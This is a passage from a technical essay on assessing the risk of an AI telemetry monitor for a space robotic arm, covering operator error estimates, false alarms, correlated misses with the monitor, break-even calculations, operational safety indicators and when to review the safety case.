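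For most tasks, teams using the same method estimated probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other three methods. Most methods ranked the tasks correctly, with a few exceptions, but many teams underestimated the hardest task, which all four crews failed. All the teams recognised the easiest task, but their estimates of how often a good crew would fail it under good conditions still varied considerably. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to choices the methods leave open, such as how to divide up a task, how long each part takes, and when to assume a crew will correct its own mistake.

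A factor of ten is the difference between 2% and 20% in the example of the correct alarm. It is also a better result than we would expect from the International Study, possibly because some analysts had taken part in that study and learned from it.

Neither study was large enough to estimate small probabilities. Seven failures in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 93%, which is enough to show that a prediction of 1% was wrong. But when none of 14 crews fails, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so the result cannot distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Both studies also defined their tasks as things the crew had to do, usually by a deadline, so they tested predictions of omission and provide almost no evidence about whether anyone can predict h.

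### Digital control rooms and AI support

The older methods date from when control rooms were full of dials and switches. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, replaces SPAR-H's division into diagnosis and action with five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. The extra detail would be useful for the arm, because failing to notice an alarm and not believing it need different remedies.

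Researchers have recently looked for the missing data in plant records. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface problems, such as misleading labels or layouts, in 42.6% of the events. No whole number out of 59 gives that percentage, so it may come from a slightly different set. The odds that operators had departed from the procedure were 2.35 times as high when there was an interface problem.

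An odds ratio of 2.35 can mean a smaller increase in probability. If operators departed from the procedure in half of the events without an interface problem, it would mean that they did so in 70% of the events with one. More importantly, the reports cover only occasions when something went wrong, so nobody can turn these figures into an error probability without knowing how often operators used the same displays successfully. Xiao and colleagues say that they are not trying to establish causal estimates for plants in general. They checked their findings with simulator tasks in which people verified readings, and confusion over what the display meant accounted for 27.3% of the errors that the interface caused. This supports their explanation of how such errors happen, but checking readings is much simpler than handling an emergency.

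In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a model from 212 event reports to predict how well operators understand what is going on. They tested it in simulator experiments with a ruptured steam generator tube, and its predictions differed from the measured scores by 13.8% on average. However, the scores came from a questionnaire in which operators rated their own awareness. A complacent operator might give a high rating because the monitor has been quiet, so the model could predict the score well but fail to identify the danger.

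There is less evidence about AI support. Wen tries to combine AI failures and human errors in one calculation, but counts ordinary automatic control systems as AI and takes many of the probabilities from industry practice. The formaldehyde plant experiment described earlier is closer to the arm's situation and measured people's errors directly, but most participants were students. None of this work gives a multiplier that an analyst could apply to flight controllers who have had an AI monitor for a year.

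### The dispute over "human error"

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to put a probability on operator error. Sidney Dekker argues that human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in a system, and that calling it a cause ends the investigation too early. Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, one of the methods in the International Study, later questioned whether "human error" is a useful category. On this view, an error is a label that people attach to an outcome afterwards, and it makes little sense to give an operator a failure rate as one would a valve, because the display, the workload and the procedure largely determine the outcome.

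The Halden experiments provide good evidence that the probability of operator error depends on the situation. In the basic version of the tube rupture, one of the 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged steam generator too late. In the complex version, with a broken steam line and no radiation readings to point to the leak, seven of the same 14 were too late. The operators' skill had not changed between the two. A reliability estimate of 93% from the basic version would have been far too high for the complex one, in which only half the crews acted in time.

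People who use the methods can reply that they already agree that conditions matter, which is why the methods include performance shaping factors. In the example of the correct alarm, the largest multiplier was for the display. They can also say that nobody needs to take the number literally. A team can still use it to rank tasks by difficulty and spend its money on the worst one, or to set an upper bound on the risk. The NRC describes a sensible ranking as one of the discipline's fundamental goals.

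The evidence supports the argument about ranking better than the one about bounds. Most methods ranked the tasks well in the US study, but many did not in the International Study, especially for the tube rupture. No method in the International Study was consistently conservative, and the NRC warns that regulators often assume one is. A team therefore can't call its figure conservative just because it used a method reputed to be so.

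The critics' point is a good reason to attach conditions to every estimate for the arm. The claim that operators miss 2% of true alarms is misleading without its conditions, such as "with this display, at one false alarm every five sessions." With the conditions attached, readers can see when the figure stops applying, and that the remedy for a bad figure is usually a better display or fewer false alarms rather than reprimanding the operator.

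### When no figure is defensible

A team without a defensible figure can use a deliberately pessimistic one. Layer of protection analysis, a simplified method common in chemical plants, typically uses a 10% probability that an operator will fail to respond to an alarm, according to Wen. That looks cautious compared with an estimate of 2%, but not compared with the 50% for a desensitised operator or the 70% of crews who failed with faulty gauges.

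When the monitor is compared with the baseline, a pessimistic estimate of operator error is cautious only if it makes the monitor look worse. Overestimating how often operators ignore the AI's alarms does this, but overestimating how often they miss faults in manual review makes the monitor look better. A team that used pessimistic figures throughout could therefore end up with an argument that favours the monitor.

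A bound is more useful when the team first works out how good the operators need to be. In the earlier example, where 30% of anomalies went unmitigated without the AI and the monitor had a recall of 90%, the monitor reduced u as long as operators failed on fewer than about 27% of the anomalies it reported. The team therefore needs to show only that the failure rate is below that threshold, without determining whether it is 2% or 20%.

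Ten successes in a simulator trial would be useful evidence that operators fail less than 27% of the time, because at that failure rate they would have only about a 4% chance of handling ten independent alarms in a row. The alarms would have to come after a realistic history of false ones, which is difficult to arrange. Small probabilities need far larger trials. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 false alarms lead to a harmful action would take about 3,000 false alarms with no harmful action. The team should still record what operators say and do in a smaller trial, as the Halden staff did with video and interviews, because this may reveal harmful responses that nobody had listed.

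The team can also change the system so that the claim depends less on the figure, for instance by adding the software mentioned earlier that prevents a violent stop while an astronaut is on the arm. The team then needs evidence that the software works and that the arm can still stop soon enough when a brake really is slipping, but it no longer needs to know whether h for a violent stop is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

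## Calculating the risk and judging the claim

An invented example shows when the AI monitor lowers the risk and which figures this depends on. Suppose operators run the arm for 1,000 sessions, ten of which contain one anomaly each. Suppose also that all unmitigated anomalies and harmful actions are equally severe, so the general formula for safety risk becomes a count of harmful events.

In the baseline system, the fixed rules and the operators together miss 20% of the anomalies, or two of the ten. Operators also cause harm in healthy sessions about once in 10,000 sessions, or 0.1 times in 1,000. The baseline risk is therefore 2.1 harmful events per 1,000 sessions.

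The team then adds a monitor that makes one judgement per session:

- Its recall is 70% and its specificity is 95%.
- Operators mishandle 2% of its true alarms.
- Operators act harmfully after 1% of its false alarms.
- The 0.1 harmful actions from the baseline still occur.

The recall is well below the 96.7% that Gasperski and colleagues measured on generated cases, because monitors have missed many more anomalies in tests on real satellite telemetry.

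### How many alarms are real

The monitor reports seven of the ten anomalies. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 normal sessions, which is 49.5 on average. Only 7 of the resulting 56.5 alarms, or 12%, are real.

Better recall would barely change this, because a monitor that caught all ten anomalies would still produce about five false alarms for each true one. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 9.9, and 41% of alarms would then be true.

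The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common anomalies are. If 20 sessions in 1,000 had an anomaly, 22% of alarms would be real, but if only one did, 1.4% would be. *Transferable Deep Learning for Multivariate Spacecraft Telemetry Anomaly Detection* gives an anomaly density below 2% for the European Space Agency's benchmark. The invented 1% is therefore not unusually low, although the benchmark figure is a share of telemetry and the invented one is a share of sessions.

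### Adding up the harm

The total depends on how many of the monitor's three misses the operators also miss. They might still miss 20%, as they did before, or complacency might raise the rate to 50%.

| Harmful events per 1,000 sessions | Baseline | Monitor, operators miss 20% | Monitor, operators miss 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported anomalies that operators mishandle | n/a | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Unreported anomalies that operators miss | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
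| Harmful actions after false alarms | n/a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Other harmful actions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **2.10** | **1.34** | **2.24** |

At 20%, the monitor reduces the risk by about a third. At 50%, it increases the risk slightly, because the harm from false alarms outweighs the drop in unmitigated anomalies from 2 in the baseline to 1.64. Counting only unmitigated anomalies would make the risk seem to have fallen by 18%.

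To find the break-even point, let c be the share of the monitor's misses that operators also miss. The two systems are equally risky when

0.14 + 3c + 0.495 + 0.1 = 2.1

which gives a c of about 45%. The team can therefore claim a reduction only if it can show that c is lower than this.

The break-even point moves if the harms differ in severity. A needless stop might bruise an astronaut, while a failed brake could kill one. If a harmful action is only a tenth as severe as an unmitigated anomaly, the baseline risk is 2.01 and c can rise to about 60% before the benefit disappears. A monitor with a c of 50% would then reduce risk instead of increasing it. The team should set the relative severities before it sees the results; otherwise it could choose values that favour the monitor.

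### Comparing the total with a limit

Suppose the space agency and the crew's representatives have set a tolerable level of 0.5 harmful events per 1,000 sessions. Even the better case, at 1.34, is more than twice that level. The baseline also exceeds it, so the monitor would reduce the danger of an already intolerable operation, but not enough to make it safe.

More careful operators alone could not bring the total within the limit. Even if they caught every anomaly that the monitor missed, the total would still be about 0.74, because of mishandled alarms and harmful actions. A monitor with 95% recall and 99% specificity would reduce the total to 0.49, just inside the limit, if operators still failed to catch only 20% of the anomalies it missed. If they failed to catch 50%, the total would be 0.64, which is over the limit again. The agency might do better to replace the worn parts that cause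 the anomalies.

### Why the two miss rates cannot be multiplied

The better case assumes that the monitor's three misses are ordinary anomalies, of which operators will miss the usual 20%. This amounts to multiplying the two miss rates (30% × 20% = 6%), which gives 0.6 of the ten anomalies. The assumption deserves more suspicion than any of the figures.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes the same calculation for AI assistants that help laboratory researchers notice hazards. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, a table in the paper gives a 6% chance that both miss a given hazard. Radpour rightly argues that testers should judge the person and the AI together. Radpour also warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous, but expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, partly because software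 doesn't get tired.

Fatigue is only one reason why people miss things. The monitor and the operators read the same telemetry, and a faint signal in noisy data is hard for both. Suppose that half of the anomalies are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy anomalies | Hard anomalies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Operators miss | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Both miss | 0.4% | 18% | 9.2% |

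The average miss rates are the same as before, but 9.2% of anomalies now get past both the monitor and the operator, instead of 6%. Operators miss about 31% of the anomalies that the monitor misses, although they are no more complacent than in the baseline. In general, the chance that both miss an anomaly is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across types of anomaly. The covariance is positive when the same types are hard for both, and here it is 3.2 percentage points.

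We cannot tell from the averages alone whether the monitor helps. If it catches both anomalies that operators would have missed, c is zero and the total is about 0.74. If it misses both, c is 67% and the total is about 2.74, which is worse than the baseline. In that case, the monitor catches only anomalies that operators would have found anyway. The real total could be anywhere between these two figures, and would be lowest for a monitor designed to detect the subtle anomalies that people overlook.

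In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi studied this problem for people who use a computer aid to look for signs of cancer in X-ray films. They concentrated on how far human and machine failures coincide, which is not the focus of most methods of human reliability assessment. For the arm, the complacency test that compares operators with and without the AI can also measure c, if it uses the anomalies that the monitor missed.

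Complacency then adds to any overlap. Radpour's table also includes a tired researcher who finds only 50% of hazards alone and 85% with the AI, a gain of 35 percentage points. The arm's operators also miss 50% in the complacent case, but the monitor caused their decline, so the gain should be measured against the attentive operators of the baseline, who found 80%. That makes it at most five points, before counting any mishandled or false alarms. False alarms, which Radpour describes as mere "operational friction", cause more than a third of the remaining risk in the arm's better case.

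Even a careful operator would probably miss more anomalies after the monitor stays silent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes an ideal user who knows how often the automation errs and uses Bayes' law to combine its output with what they see. This user needs less evidence of a problem after an alarm and more after silence. In the example, the odds against an anomaly are 99 to 1 at the start of a session and about 314 to 1 after the monitor stays silent. An operator who weighs the costs of a mistake the same way in both cases should therefore require evidence about 3.2 times as strong before acting after silence.

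A standard model of detection can convert this into a miss rate. It assumes that the operator's impressions of healthy and faulty telemetry follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A miss rate of 20% rises to about 32% if their centres are three standard deviations apart, and to about 40% if they are two apart. Both figures are below the break-even point of 45%, but much closer to it than 20% is, even though the operator has not been careless. The team therefore cannot assume that c will stay at 20% just because it has hired conscientious people. The ideal user still distinguishes faults from normal behaviour at least as well overall, because the alarms make up for the extra caution after silence. Real operators may not adjust so well, since they rarely know the monitor's error rates.

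### Which figures decide the verdict

To find the most important inputs, the team can start from the better case and change one input at a time until the monitor no longer reduces risk.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss an anomaly that the monitor missed | 20% | 45% |
| Operators act harmfully after a false alarm | 1% | 2.5% |
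| Operators mishandle a true alarm | 2% | 13% |
| Specificity | 95% | 87% |
| Recall | 70% | 28% |
| Sessions with an anomaly, per 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Operators miss an anomaly in the baseline, and equally often after silence | 20% | 9% |

The estimate of recall has the most room for error. The monitor would still reduce the risk if recall were 50% instead of 70%. The figures for operators' behaviour have much less room for error because the evidence for them is weaker. For example, the break-even value of 13% for mishandled alarms lies between the 2% and 20% that SPAR-H gave with different ratings of the display. A team that can fund only one more study should probably choose an operator trial over a larger test of the AI model.

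As anomalies become rarer, the monitor prevents less harm, but its false alarms cause just as much. With fewer than about four anomalies in 1,000 sessions, this monitor would increase the risk. A monitor that makes an ageing arm safer could therefore make a new arm more dangerous.

Changing one input at a time can also hide a combination that reverses the verdict. If h is the chance of a harmful action after a false alarm, and the other inputs stay as they are, the monitor reduces risk only when

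3c + 49.5h < 1.86

The monitor passes this test when c is 35% and h is 1%, and also when c is 20% and h is 2%. If c is 35% and h is 2%, the total rises to 2.28 and the monitor fails.

Wen recommends giving each human error probability as a range from best to worst case. If c ranges from 10% to 50%, the chance of mishandling a true alarm from 1% to 20%, and h from 0.3% to 3%, then the total ranges from about 0.6 to 4.5, compared with the baseline of 2.1. The worst case is unlikely, because an operator who distrusts the alarms enough to mishandle many of them will probably also keep checking when the monitor is silent. But the team would need evidence of this before excluding the worst case.

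### Measuring the risk in operation

A claim that was true at launch can become false without an accident to reveal it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to get more work done. Nothing goes wrong at first, so everyone assumes the system is as safe as before. On the arm, operators might stop double-checking a joint before each manoeuvre, or engineers might raise the alarm threshold after complaints about false alarms.

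Denney and Pai track such changes with safety indicators. Each indicator has a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the time or number of events over which the team measures the metric. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the use of these indicators for autonomous vehicles to the standard UL 4600, which ties each indicator to a claim in the safety case. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of sessions per week, is not tied to a claim.

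For the arm, the team could use these indicators:

| What the team counts | Expected | Review the case at |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5 in 100 sessions | 10 |
| Anomalies that the monitor missed and someone found later | 3 in 1,000 sessions | 7 |
| Planted faults that operators miss while the monitor is silent | 4 in 20 faults | 8 |
| Commands that operators send after a false alarm before checking the telemetry | 5 in 50 false alarms | 10 |

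If nothing has changed, each count has roughly a 3% chance of reaching its threshold. The commands in the last row serve as an early warning, because the harmful actions themselves are too rare for their count to reveal a change quickly. At the expected rate of one harmful action in 2,000 sessions, operators could become several times more dangerous before anyone noticed.

The indicators differ greatly in how quickly they would reveal a problem. If c rose to the break-even point of 45%, a single batch of 20 planted faults would reach the threshold about 75% of the time. If the monitor missed twice as many anomalies, the count of misses would reach its threshold in only about 40% of 1,000-session periods. That count also leaves out anomalies that nobody has found, so the team should look for more when technicians inspect the arm.

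### From measurements back to the risk

*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine learning components, points out that runtime monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not the probability that it will fail. A breach of the false-alarm threshold would likewise show that something had changed, but not whether the monitor still reduced risk.

Denney and Pai fill this gap by putting the counts back into the risk model. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to steer itself along a runway. One safeguard is supposed to disengage the network when it fails. In 32 invented tests, this safeguard works 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 75%. Later, someone lets the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, and it fails in four of ten taxi operations by the original standard. Denney and Pai combine the test results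 with the new ones:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 71%

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The calculated chance that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. They divide the new figure by the approved one to get a risk ratio of 1.49, but the event stays in the same cell of their risk matrix. When someone also delays the emergency braking, the ratio rises to about 15, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

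They keep counting failures by the original standard after the safeguard changes. Otherwise, if the arm's engineers moved the deadline for an overheating motor from nine to twelve minutes, late responses would seem to become rarer even though the operators were no faster.

The method can still give misleading results when the numbers are small. Denney and Pai suggest a threshold of two failures in ten operations. A safeguard exactly as reliable as in the tests would exceed this about 47% of the time, so the team would investigate many breaches caused only by chance.

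Combining test results with operational ones also assumes that the tests were representative, as Denney and Pai acknowledge. Suppose the 2% figure for mishandled alarms came from a trial in which operators mishandled two of 100 alarms, and they then mishandle two of the seven alarms in the first 1,000 sessions. The combined estimate is 4 ÷ 107, or 3.7%, which adds only about 0.12 events to the total. But if the true rate were 2%, the chance of two or more failures in seven would be less than 1%. The trial was probably unrealistic, and averaging its results with the new ones would hide this. The team should instead find out what happened and give the trial less weight.

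Some changes happen within a session. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car whose estimated ability to detect obstacles changes with the light, fog and rain. A similar estimate could show the arm's operators that the monitor is less reliable when a joint is cold. It would supplement the long-term counts rather than replace them, because an estimate for today's conditions cannot show that operators have become complacent over a year.

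### When to review the case

The German Space Operations Center has used an AI monitor called ATHMoS on the satellite missions TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes how the center's engineers report unexpected detections and missed anomalies on an internal wiki and discuss them in regular meetings. The engineers can also relabel a false alarm as normal, and the developers use the new label in retraining after someone has verified it.

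This should reduce false alarms, but it could also make the monitor miss a real fault that looks similar. The software retrains one model every night and another every week, leaving out the high-priority anomalies it has already detected. Readings from a bearing that wears too slowly to trigger a high-priority alarm could therefore enter the training data as normal. Helmsauer and colleagues plan to let engineers mark such periods as anomalous. They say that ATHMoS has detected all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, but they don't give the counts needed to calculate a reliable recall.

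Retraining also makes it hard to collect evidence. Koopman and Widen mention a similar problem with robotaxis, whose makers add up miles driven with different versions of the software. If the arm's monitor changed every night, 1,000 sessions would cover hundreds of slightly different monitors. The team could freeze the model for a fixed period, or test each new version on the same recordings and reject any that misses an anomaly its predecessor caught. Helmsauer and colleagues use automated tests on real and synthetic telemetry, and plan to run major new versions alongside the old one before switching. The arm's team could also run both versions together, hiding the new version's alarms from operators.

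*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which concerns a safety case for an AI model, recommends stating in advance what will trigger a reassessment. Its examples include model updates and changes in how people use the system. For the arm, the list should include:

- a new version of the model, the display or the fixed rules
- a repair or recalibration that changes the telemetry
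- a new task, or more sessions per mission than the case assumed
- a change in training, staffing or the amount of manual review
- an indicator that reaches its threshold
- any accident or near miss, whether or not the monitor was involved

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that engineers respond to a breach by first looking for its root cause. They may then need to change the argument, or only to recalibrate an assumption or a threshold, especially soon after launch. But raising a threshold whenever the system breaches it is a form of practical drift. Before raising one, the development team should recalculate the total risk and then get approval from someone outside the team.

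### Questions for a reviewer

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, include "What is the system?" and "How good does it have to be?" among their key questions for assurance. A reviewer of the arm's safety case could start with these and continue with questions about the calculation:

1. Which version of the monitor, which operators and which missions does the claim cover?
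2. What is the baseline, what is the tolerable level, and did the people at risk agree to it?
3. What share of alarms will be real in service, and did the operator trial use a similar share?
4. Did the team measure how often operators miss what the monitor misses, or did it multiply two averages?
5. How far could each estimate of operator behaviour be wrong before the monitor stopped reducing risk?
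6. Would different severities, or rarer anomalies, reverse the result?
7. Which measurements would make the team switch the monitor off, and who has the authority to do it?
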